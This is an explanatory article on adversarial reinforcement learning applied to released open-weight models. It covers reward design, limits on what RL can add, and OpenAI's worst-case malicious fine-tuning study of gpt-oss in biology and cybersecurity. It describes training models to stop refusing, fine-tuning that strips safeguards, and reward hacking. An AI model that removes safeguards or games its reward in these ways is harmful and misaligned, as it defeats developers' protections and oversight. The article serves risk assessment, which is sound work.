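# Reinforcement learning by adversaries on released model weights

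## Open weights, reinforcement learning and who sets the reward

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines, while others publish them. Anyone who downloads published weights can run the model or train it further without asking its developer (the organisation that trained and released it).

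Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt a task, scoring the attempts with a grader, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer might use RL to make a model good at mathematics and programming, and leave out tasks that it considers dangerous. An adversary, meaning anyone who trains released weights further to gain a harmful capability, can try to add those tasks. The decision whether to publish the weights depends partly on how well that works, what it costs, and how it compares with teaching a model facts that the developer kept out of its training.

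An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. It need not be "open source". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers that publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves, so an adversary usually starts with a finished model but without the tasks and graders used to train it. The download is fairly small. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8-gibibyte file and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training it further takes more hardware than running it.

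### How a model gets its weights

A language model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each weight is the strength of one connection between units. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights so that the next output comes a little closer to it. The kinds of training described here all change the same weights but use different targets.

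In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large corpus of text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Most of the information about the world in a model's weights comes from pretraining, because that information makes text easier to predict.

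In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example texts or answers and trains the model to reproduce them. Supplying the answers is slow and expensive for hard problems. Guo and colleagues also argue that imitation can limit a model, because people who write out a solution tend to omit the checking and second thoughts that led to it.

RL requires tasks and a way to score attempts at them, but not example answers. An RL environment consists of a set of tasks, the tools the model may use (such as a web browser or a program that runs code) and a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person. Reward design means choosing which tasks to train on and what earns a high score.

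### One step of reinforcement learning

*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical round of RL into rollout, reward, advantage and update. The task of multiplying 17 by 24 can illustrate these steps in order.

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at one task. The model picks each token partly at random, so several rollouts on the same question will differ. In this example, the model makes eight rollouts, and two of them reach the correct answer, 408. The grader is a few lines of code that compare each rollout's final number with 408. It gives 1 to each rollout that matches and 0 to each of the others, and it doesn't check the working.

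The training program now has to turn eight scores into a direction for the weights. It does so by comparing each score with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

The index *i* numbers the rollouts, here from 1 to 8. *R_i* is the score of rollout *i*, and mean(*R*) is the group's average score. The denominator, std(*R*), is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how far they typically lie from that average. The advantage, *A_i*, measures how much better or worse rollout *i* did than the model's usual attempt at this question, in standard deviations.

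With two successes in eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If the model later solves the same problem six times out of eight, each correct rollout gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A correct rollout therefore has a larger effect on the weights when successes are rare.

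The update changes the weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in other rollouts become less probable. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a clumsy line of working is reinforced if the final answer was right, and useless habits disappear only over many rollouts.

Two brakes keep the model from lurching. Let *r* be the probability of an output under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The program maximises

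$$\min\big(r A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where "clip" holds *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number chosen in advance. Once a good rollout has become more probable by the permitted amount, pushing it further earns nothing. The other brake is a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift away from those of a reference copy. Whoever runs the training sets both.

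*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced this method as group relative policy optimization. The previous standard technique trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score. Using the group average instead saves a good deal of memory and computing.

If all eight rollouts fail, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives an advantage of zero divided by zero. *ReMaRL* (2026) uses a common fix, adding a small positive constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage exactly zero. The model then learns nothing from that question, and the same happens when all eight rollouts succeed. RL of this kind therefore works on tasks that the model sometimes gets right, which is one source of its limits.

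Within those limits the effect can be large. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way directly from the pretrained weights, without supervised fine-tuning first. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed a set format. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (This measure is called pass@1, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.) Nobody had shown the model how to reason through such problems, but its pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues credit that text with giving the model plausible solutions for RL to select from.

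### The same procedure with a different reward

The formula takes scores as input, and the grader determines what they measure, so nothing limits it to arithmetic. Guo and colleagues write that the reward "decides the direction of RL optimization", and their own project contains several harmless examples of this.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. When the team trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but the results slightly worse. In the last part of training, the team also added reward models, which are networks trained to score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which answers a judge prefers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while the score on AIME, a mathematics test, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8.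 The largest improvement was in the area the new reward targeted, although earlier stages had already rewarded mathematics heavily and left less to gain there.

Guo and colleagues did little RL on software engineering when training DeepSeek-R1, because grading each attempt took too long, and they report no great improvement there over DeepSeek's previous model. DeepSeek-R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators. They expected to fix this in the next version because, they said, an RL environment for tool use is "not hard to build". Since DeepSeek published R1's weights, anyone else with the same skills and equipment could also build such an environment and train the model in it.

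### What release hands over

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered its users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not reverse in the same way. When the paper was written, that model had more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

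Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual misusers. A determined misuser can still find a copy that somebody else has stored or uploaded again. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Companies rely on filters to screen the inputs and outputs of models they host, but these filters are separate software, and a user who holds the weights can leave them switched off.

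Together with the way RL works, this gives an argument in five steps:

1. A reward acts only during a training run. The grader is a separate thing, and the finished model does not contain it.
2. The run leaves its effects in the weights. Those effects are all that remains of the developer's reward design.
3. Release hands the weights to others, and with them the choice of every later reward.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
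5. Leaving a task out of training therefore does not stop someone else from adding it.

Developers acknowledge that further training could remove the safeguards from released models. OpenAI wrote in its model card that determined attackers could train the gpt-oss models to bypass refusals or "directly optimize for harm", and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. Guo and colleagues also concede that fine-tuning a public model could undo its built-in protections.

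The conclusion establishes only that an adversary may try, not whether the attempt would succeed or how many people could afford it. The model has to succeed at the task some of the time, or the advantages are all zero. The grader also has to be hard to fool. When Guo and colleagues ran RL for too long against a reward model, the trained model learned to raise its score without giving better answers, a failure known as reward hacking. An adversary with a poor grader would have the same problem. Someone also has to pay for the computing and write the tasks. Even a successful run may make little practical difference if other models or ordinary tools already offer the same help. The risk that a release adds beyond those alternatives is usually called marginal risk.

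### Willingness, skill and knowledge

"Leaving something out" of a model can mean three different things. For a harmless job such as filling in a tax return, the model has to agree to do it, know the current rates and allowances, and get through a long form without losing its place, noticing when two figures disagree and going back to correct the wrong one. A model can fail at any one of these and still be good at the other two.

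OpenAI worked on willingness, skills and knowledge in gpt-oss. It trained the models to refuse certain requests. It chose the problems for RL, mostly from coding, mathematics and science, and so decided which skills to reward. It also used pretraining data filtering, which removes documents on chosen topics before pretraining so that the model does not learn them. OpenAI filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

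Willingness is the easiest of the three for an outsider to change. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable, so a weak model may still be able to do very little.

The argument about rewards applies most directly to skill, because RL mainly trains skill at carrying out tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of malicious fine-tuning (MFT), OpenAI's name for training a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous domain in order to measure the worst case. One kind removes refusals and the other raises ability in the domain. According to the paper, the second need not involve harmful material, because dangerous ability can also be a by-product of training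 in general science or cybersecurity. A developer that rewards those skills and leaves out only the openly dangerous exercises may have withheld less dangerous ability than it intended.

RL is unlikely to teach a model a fact it never learned, because RL strengthens what turns up in the model's own rollouts, and such a fact would turn up only by a lucky guess. An adversary can instead train the model on documents that contain the fact, or use in-context retrieval, which gives the model the document at the time of use, for example through a search tool. Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as showing that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it targets a tendency such as refusing harmful requests.

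A single test score can combine the effects of fewer refusals, added skill and added knowledge. In the study by Wallace and colleagues, the released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the human experts. Part of the rise came from the end of the refusals and part from greater ability in biology, but the score does not show how much came from each. Most of the study's other biology tests were proxy benchmarks, which use harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. The released model rarely refused those, so a gain there is better evidence of added skill or knowledge.

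## What further reinforcement learning can and cannot add to a model

An adversary can choose any reward, but RL works only on tasks that the released model sometimes gets right. A short calculation gives the minimum success rate. An argument based on information explains why RL is a poor way to teach facts. Researchers still disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it reliable at things it could already sometimes do.

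### Why some attempts have to succeed

When every rollout in a group receives the same score, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as the multiplication example showed. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this failure is hard to spot because the scores are valid and the usual training curves look stable.

Let *p* be the chance that one rollout succeeds and *K* the number of rollouts in a group. If the rollouts are independent,

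$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With 16 rollouts per group, the chance of getting anything to learn from falls quickly as the task gets harder:

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | Groups needed, on average, to see one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run used about 5.3 million rollouts (10,400 steps of 512). If all of them had been attempts at one question that the model had a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly, DeepSeek could have expected about five correct answers, or more if training on the first few had raised the model's chance of success.

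In practice *p* doesn't stay fixed. The model uses the same weights for every question, so practice on one can raise its chance of success on another, and a question that gives no signal at first may give some later. The barrier is therefore strongest when the model fails at a whole family of tasks and has no easier related tasks to learn from. Groups without a signal are common even in ordinary training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trained models to operate phone screens and found that the share of groups with identical scores tended to grow during training, as the model became consistently right on some tasks and consistently wrong on others. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's performance. Some of that correlation is expected, since a better model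 fails every rollout on fewer problems.

The zero also depends on the formula. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used a variant in which every failed rollout counts as −1 even when the whole group fails. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is RL with a grader that checks answers automatically.) Training on such a group makes the model less likely to repeat its wrong answers. That can help when only a few plausible answers remain, but ruling out sixteen of a million possible answers makes almost no difference.

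### How little information a score carries

A pass-or-fail score has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If one outcome is much likelier than the other, learning the outcome is less informative. The average information per rollout, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p)\log_2(1 - p)$$

This gives a full bit at *p* = 0.5, about 0.47 at 0.1, about 0.011 at 0.001 and about 0.00002 at one in a million. The blog post *bits per sample* explains that training against an equally strong opponent works well in games because the model wins about half the time, when each result gives the most information.

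Pretraining text provides much more information per token than reinforcement learning does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) compares one bit per rollout, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with up to log₂ *V* bits per token in pretraining, where *V* is the number of different tokens the model can produce. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is about 17 bits per token. Most tokens carry less because a trained model can already partly predict them, but the gap is still enormous.

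A fact that is one of a million equally likely answers, such as the six-digit number on a stranger's library card, takes about 20 bits to specify. A document that contains the number supplies those bits in a few tokens. A model guessing blindly would need about a million attempts, on average, to hit it once, and each miss would rule out just one number. The personal blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs on a similar task, memorising a random number between 1 and *N*. The results matched the prediction that learning from a right-or-wrong score takes a number of attempts proportional to *N*, while the number of examples needed to learn from seeing the answer does not grow with *N*.

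Teaching facts this way is also usually unnecessary. The grader has to recognise the right number to score the guesses, so whoever built it usually has the number already and can simply give the model the text. RL makes more sense where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as when a program can be checked by running tests.

RL plainly works on mathematics, even though the same arithmetic might seem to prove that it can hardly teach anything. This may be partly because choosing among methods the model already has takes few bits. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that, for RL, even a very small set did as well as training all the weights, which suggests that an RL run has little to store. So little information severely limits RL's ability to teach a fact nobody can guess,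 but matters much less for a skill whose parts are already in the model.

### What makes successes less rare

An adversary can improve on the released model's starting odds of success. Researchers have found several ways to do this, all developed for harmless tasks such as mathematics. Each requires something besides more rollouts.

Partial credit is the most direct remedy. If somebody told the guesser whether each guess at the library number was too high or too low, about 20 guesses would be enough instead of a million. For longer tasks, *bits per sample* describes a grader that gives credit for sound early reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. The scores in a group then differ, so the advantages are no longer zero. However, the model learns to earn the partial credit, and training drifts towards reward hacking if good-looking first steps don't lead to good results.

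Starting with easier tasks can help even more. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, one mistake spoils the result, and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so RL on the whole task has almost no successes to reinforce. RL on the individual steps has many, because half the attempts at each step succeed. If that training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete the whole task about 12% of the time, which is often enough to train on directly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds complex abilities in roughly this way, by improving sub-tasks that the model can already solve.

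Worked examples help by showing the model part of the solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) began with hard problems, of which ordinary RL solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. The training program gave the model the opening of a worked solution to finish, and adjusted the length of the opening so that some attempts succeeded. A substantial share of the problems that had given no training signal became learnable, and the model received no openings in the final tests. However, the method requires existing solutions to the training problems.

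Such help may not carry over well to new problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on physics problems that it almost never solved, and tried five ways of supplying the physical set-up (roughly, which equation to use). The hints changed what the model did during training, but Yang could not show that they improved its results on new problems any more than plain RL did. This was a single small run, so it is weak evidence that the approach fails in general.

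Search tools let a model look up facts it lacks, such as the library number, instead of guessing them. They don't supply missing skill, but RL can train the model to search, read and combine what it finds. The facts it can find are then limited to those in the documents it can search.

### The case that RL only makes latent abilities reliable

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current dispute by comparing RL-trained models with the base models they started from, giving each model hundreds of attempts at every problem. If RL teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should still be ahead after that many attempts, but the base model should catch up if RL only makes existing solutions more frequent.

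They measured this with pass@k. For each problem they drew *n* attempts, counted the *c* correct ones, and estimated the chance that a random selection of *k* of those attempts would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. At small *k*, a high score requires reliable success. When *k* equals *n*, one success is enough for the problem to count as solved.

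In one of their experiments, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. They compared its scores before training with those after 450 steps:

| Test problems | Pass@1 before and after | Pass@256 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The training problems | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% |
| 821 new problems from the same collection | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
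| MATH500, a different test | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

Accuracy on single attempts improved a great deal, but the set of problems that the model could solve at all shrank slightly. On the 821 new problems, the drop in pass@256 amounts to about 43 problems. The curves crossed in the same way for programming and for questions about images, and six RL algorithms gave similar results.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a similar model trained by RL solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 plus four others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model also solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

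With 256 attempts at a problem, a model could reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check this, the team read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The result was the same in programming, which is less open to lucky guesses because a program has to pass a set of tests.

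Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger model, did expand what the model could solve. It raised the whole pass@k curve. This is consistent with the information argument, because the teacher's text supplies steps that the student would rarely or never have produced.

The strongest 2026 result on this side comes from Yang, an individual researcher, who compared 20 released RL models with their base models on mathematics and physics. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and every base model had already learned to reason at length. Each model had a limit on how many tokens it could write, and Yang split the change in pass@1 into

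$$\Delta\text{pass@1} = \text{finishing} + \text{reliability} + \text{reach}$$

Finishing is the gain from answering before the limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach covers problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts. Subtracting the reverse cases tends to cancel out luck on either side.

At the tighter limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On one problem set, the trained models scored 68% under a tight limit and the base models scored 44%, but the base models reached 80% when given a looser limit. Where the base models had enough room from the start, the gain came mostly from reliability. Reach contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

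Eight failures is a low bar for calling something new, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail it eight times running in 43% of cases. Finding so little under such a generous definition is fairly persuasive evidence that the training added few new abilities. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of them, about five, held up under further attempts or a reading of the working.

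*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The pre-RL model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the improvement from a short RL run came from better answer formatting, although longer training also brought a modest gain in reasoning. In a smaller test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after RL, but that is a difference of only one problem out of 30 and so is weak evidence of a decline.

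### The case that RL can add new abilities

In the 2025 paper *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued instead that RL does expand the set of problems a model can solve if the training is long enough and carefully controlled. If so, studies of short runs end too early to show the expansion. Yang included a successor, ProRL v2, in the comparison and found that its whole gain on physics at its own training limit came from finishing within that limit. This weakens the claim but does not refute it, because Yang tested a later model and only on two subjects.

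Chen and colleagues question Yue and colleagues' interpretation of a falling pass@256. If one of eight training rollouts on a problem succeeds, the model's success rate *p* is about 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model loses rare solutions to other problems. Ordinary RL spends most of its updates on problems like this, and the resulting losses may hide new solutions in the overall score.

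Chen and colleagues followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, but a larger number of problems that the base model had solved were no longer solved. Chance explains part of these changes, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. But when they used their variant of the formula and trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests, which luck alone would not explain.

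They also built a full method that steers training towards unsolved problems. On AIME 2025, it solved 19 of 30 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 after standard RL. Its pass@256 on two larger tests was about the same as the base model's, so the clearest gain over the base model is three problems. Still, the result suggests that some of the narrowing comes from how people usually run RL and could be avoided. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which RL helps when the model's most common answer is right and does harm when the right answer is present but rare.

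The largest reported expansion comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed, trained it on teacher-written solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, and then ran RL on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Across five models, the base versions did not solve 538 test problems after 256 attempts at each. The trained versions solved 226 of these and, by subtraction, failed on 38 that the base versions had solved. A split this lopsided would be surprising if the changes were only noise. The method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5.

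Two things complicate the result. Because of the teacher's solutions, the experiment tests RL combined with a little distillation, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can add abilities. The starting scores are also strangely low. One base model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, scored only 15.2% on MATH500 in single attempts, while Yang found that smaller models, several of them from the same families, were right on 85–91% of the MATH500 problems they finished. In many of the "unsolved" problems, the model may therefore have run out of space or put its answer in the wrong form, and some of the apparent expansion may be an improvement in finishing, in Yang's sense.

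Tests on mathematics may also miss capabilities that reinforcement learning adds on other tasks. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-weight model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up that person's nationality. On 100 of these questions, the trained model solved five that the base model had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model had solved. The counts were the same on 100 questions that needed two independent searches. On mathematics without the tool, which was not part of the training, the model gained three questions and lost three.

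The numbers are small. If RL made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about one time in five, though pooling the two types of question into ten gained and two lost lowers that to about one in 25. Zhai and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train another copy of the model to imitate expert search sessions on the same 200 training questions. That copy solved 73 of the sequential questions, compared with 77 for the base model and 81 for the RL model. They found that RL had mainly improved how the model used the passages it retrieved, by favouring strategies the model already had.

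That finding brings the two camps closer than their titles suggest. In the 20-step example, RL would only have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do half the time. Yet its success rate on the whole task would have risen from one in a million to one in eight, and anybody testing the whole task would have called that a new ability. Mathematics problems are short enough for a base model to solve by luck within a few hundred attempts, but long tasks with tools may not be. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, asserts in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that scaled-up RL has let models do some tasks that no amount of extra computing at the time of use had made possible before, largely because they learned to use longer outputs productively. It offers this as a judgement and calls the public data on scaling RL thin.

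### What each answer would mean for an adversary

If RL only makes latent abilities reliable, the released model's existing abilities limit what further RL can achieve. Zhai and colleagues conclude that research effort would then be better spent on pretraining and data than on RL. An adversary would have to choose the best available model and accept its limits. A developer could estimate those limits before release by having the model attempt each problem in suitable tests hundreds of times and counting the problems it solves at least once.

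Such a ceiling would not make RL harmless. An adversary who can easily check results could run the original model many times and keep a good attempt, so training would mostly save effort. Reliability matters much more when checking is slow or a failed attempt has serious consequences. Raising the success rate on single attempts from 9.9% to 42.5%, as RL did for Qwen2.5-7B on its training problems, could make a useless assistant usable without adding any new abilities. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found would also do little to limit an adversary, who can keep the original weights and use them for whatever the trained copy can no longer do.

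If RL can create new abilities, the adversary's budget limits how capable the model can become, and testing the model before this further training would underestimate the danger, even over many attempts. To measure it, the developer would have to carry out the training itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In the experiments where abilities expanded most, the budget had to cover computing, a sequence of tasks at the right difficulty and, in the work of Cai and colleagues, a teacher that could already solve what the model could not. An adversary who relies on a teacher is limited by the best model or human expert available.

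The evidence so far favours the first answer for ordinary RL on short problems and leaves the second open for long tasks with tools, which are closer to what a serious adversary would want. Nearly all of it comes from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, on harmless tasks with automatic graders. Larger models usually succeed at least occasionally on a wider range of tasks, so RL should have more tasks to start from and a higher limit on what it can achieve. Experiments on small models are therefore more likely to understate than exaggerate what training could add to a large one.

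## OpenAI's worst-case training test on gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, together with a study of how dangerous the company could make the model by training it further. For the study, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI applied malicious fine-tuning to a near-final version in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. The team objected that refusal rates measure the model as released, while a determined attacker would change it first.

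OpenAI wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the High risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and whether the release would give the public a more dangerous open-weight model than those already available. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI also tracks a third field, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The team left it out because gpt-oss was not close to High there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

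### An adversary with OpenAI's own tools

OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, the means to collect training data on harmful skills, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. It also assumed the adversary could not build a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch.

The team trained gpt-oss with OpenAI's most effective RL methods, on the same system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few real adversaries could match that, so in this respect the test probably overstates what an outsider could do with the same money.

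Computing costs alone can't justify the assumption that the adversary is unable to build a model from scratch. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia processor common in data centres. At an illustrative two dollars an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The imagined adversary is a well-funded organisation rather than a lone amateur, so the main obstacles to developing its own model must be the expertise required, the trillions of tokens of prepared text, and the cost of the experiments that come before a successful run.

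OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with RL on a broad range of tasks, so the team expected more RL to improve particular skills but not to produce a large general improvement. The Qwen2.5-7B experiment started from a model that had not had such training and had more to gain, and RL more than quadrupled its single-attempt success on the training problems.

### Biology: fewer refusals and more searching

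The team first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's score on a general science test held up. The team tested a copy given only this training alongside the fully trained models, which helps separate the effect of willingness from the effect of skill.

To improve the model's ability in biology, the team used RL to train it to answer questions while browsing the web. The released gpt-oss can already browse, but the team gave it more practice because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves scores on tests of biological risk. The training material combined published and internal biology questions with general web-research tasks. In early experiments the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team built extra exercises for that weakness. Wallace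 and colleagues say that assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

The team measured the result with four internal tests. For comparison, it used a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert result | gpt-oss after training |
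|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form risk questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two expert marks, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
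| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in an unpublished procedure that an expert has used | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

Even the one-point lead over o3 may only reflect which version the team tested. In OpenAI's model card, which gives results for the release version, o3 came first on the tacit-knowledge questions too.

The trained gpt-oss generally scored below o3 in OpenAI's internal tests, but on average it did about as well as o3 on four further sets of questions that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On these sets it also scored about three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design problems, tasks for agents and manual probing. According to OpenAI, it found the trained model less reliable than o3 overall and its answers less deep.

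The team also tried using more compute at inference by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer. This did not improve the score on the tacit-knowledge test.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool, so added skill in biology accounts for a fairly small share. This fits the argument about information, since a model with a browser can look up a fact that RL would be very slow to teach it. An adversary seeking the same benefit would still have to train the model to comply, but could get some of the remaining benefit by connecting gpt-oss to a search tool.

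### Cybersecurity: 264 contest challenges

The team trained the cybersecurity model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. These challenges suit RL well because a program can check whether the flag is correct. The training set had 264 challenges, which were high-school level, university level or unrated, on subjects such as cryptography, web applications and the analysis of compiled programs. The model worked through a terminal on an isolated computer with common security tools installed. It could also browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions, and the team saw no cheating. The team kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them as the final test.

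After training, the model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It still scored below o3, by three percentage points according to the model card.

OpenAI scored these challenges by pass@12, estimated from 16 attempts at each. This measure can hide a gain in reliability. A model that solves a challenge on a quarter of its attempts has a 97% chance of solving it within 12. If training raised its success rate to three quarters, pass@12 would rise by only three points, although an attacker who gets a single try would be three times as likely to succeed. Experiments on mathematics suggest that RL mainly improves reliability, so this arm of the study may have used a measure that makes the effect hard to detect.

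The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. A model has to work through several steps on its own, such as finding a weakness, using it to obtain a password and moving to another machine. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, but the model card reports none even with them. The difference between the near-final and release versions may not fully explain this discrepancy, because the model card's statement covers all the models.

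A score of zero is strong evidence that a model cannot do these tasks reliably, but weaker evidence that it can never do them. The model card reports 30 trials per test. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all 30 less than 5% of the time, but one with a 2% success rate would do so more than half the time. The team also did not train on the simulated networks, so the zero shows how little the contest training carried over to longer operations, not what direct training on them would have achieved.

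### What 367 attempts means

An attacker need not succeed the first time. To estimate how far repetition could go, the team fitted a curve to the results on the professional challenges and extended it:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of attempts, *p* is the inferred chance that one attempt succeeds, and the result is a percentage. If α equals 1, the attempts are independent and the formula gives the usual probability of at least one success. If α is below 1, further attempts help less, because a model that has failed once is likely to fail again for the same reason. For example, with *p* = 0.2 and α = 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones, and the chance of success is 89% instead of nearly 100%.

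By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. Wallace and colleagues call the method naive. The curve uses the same *p* for every challenge, although some are easy and the model may never solve others.

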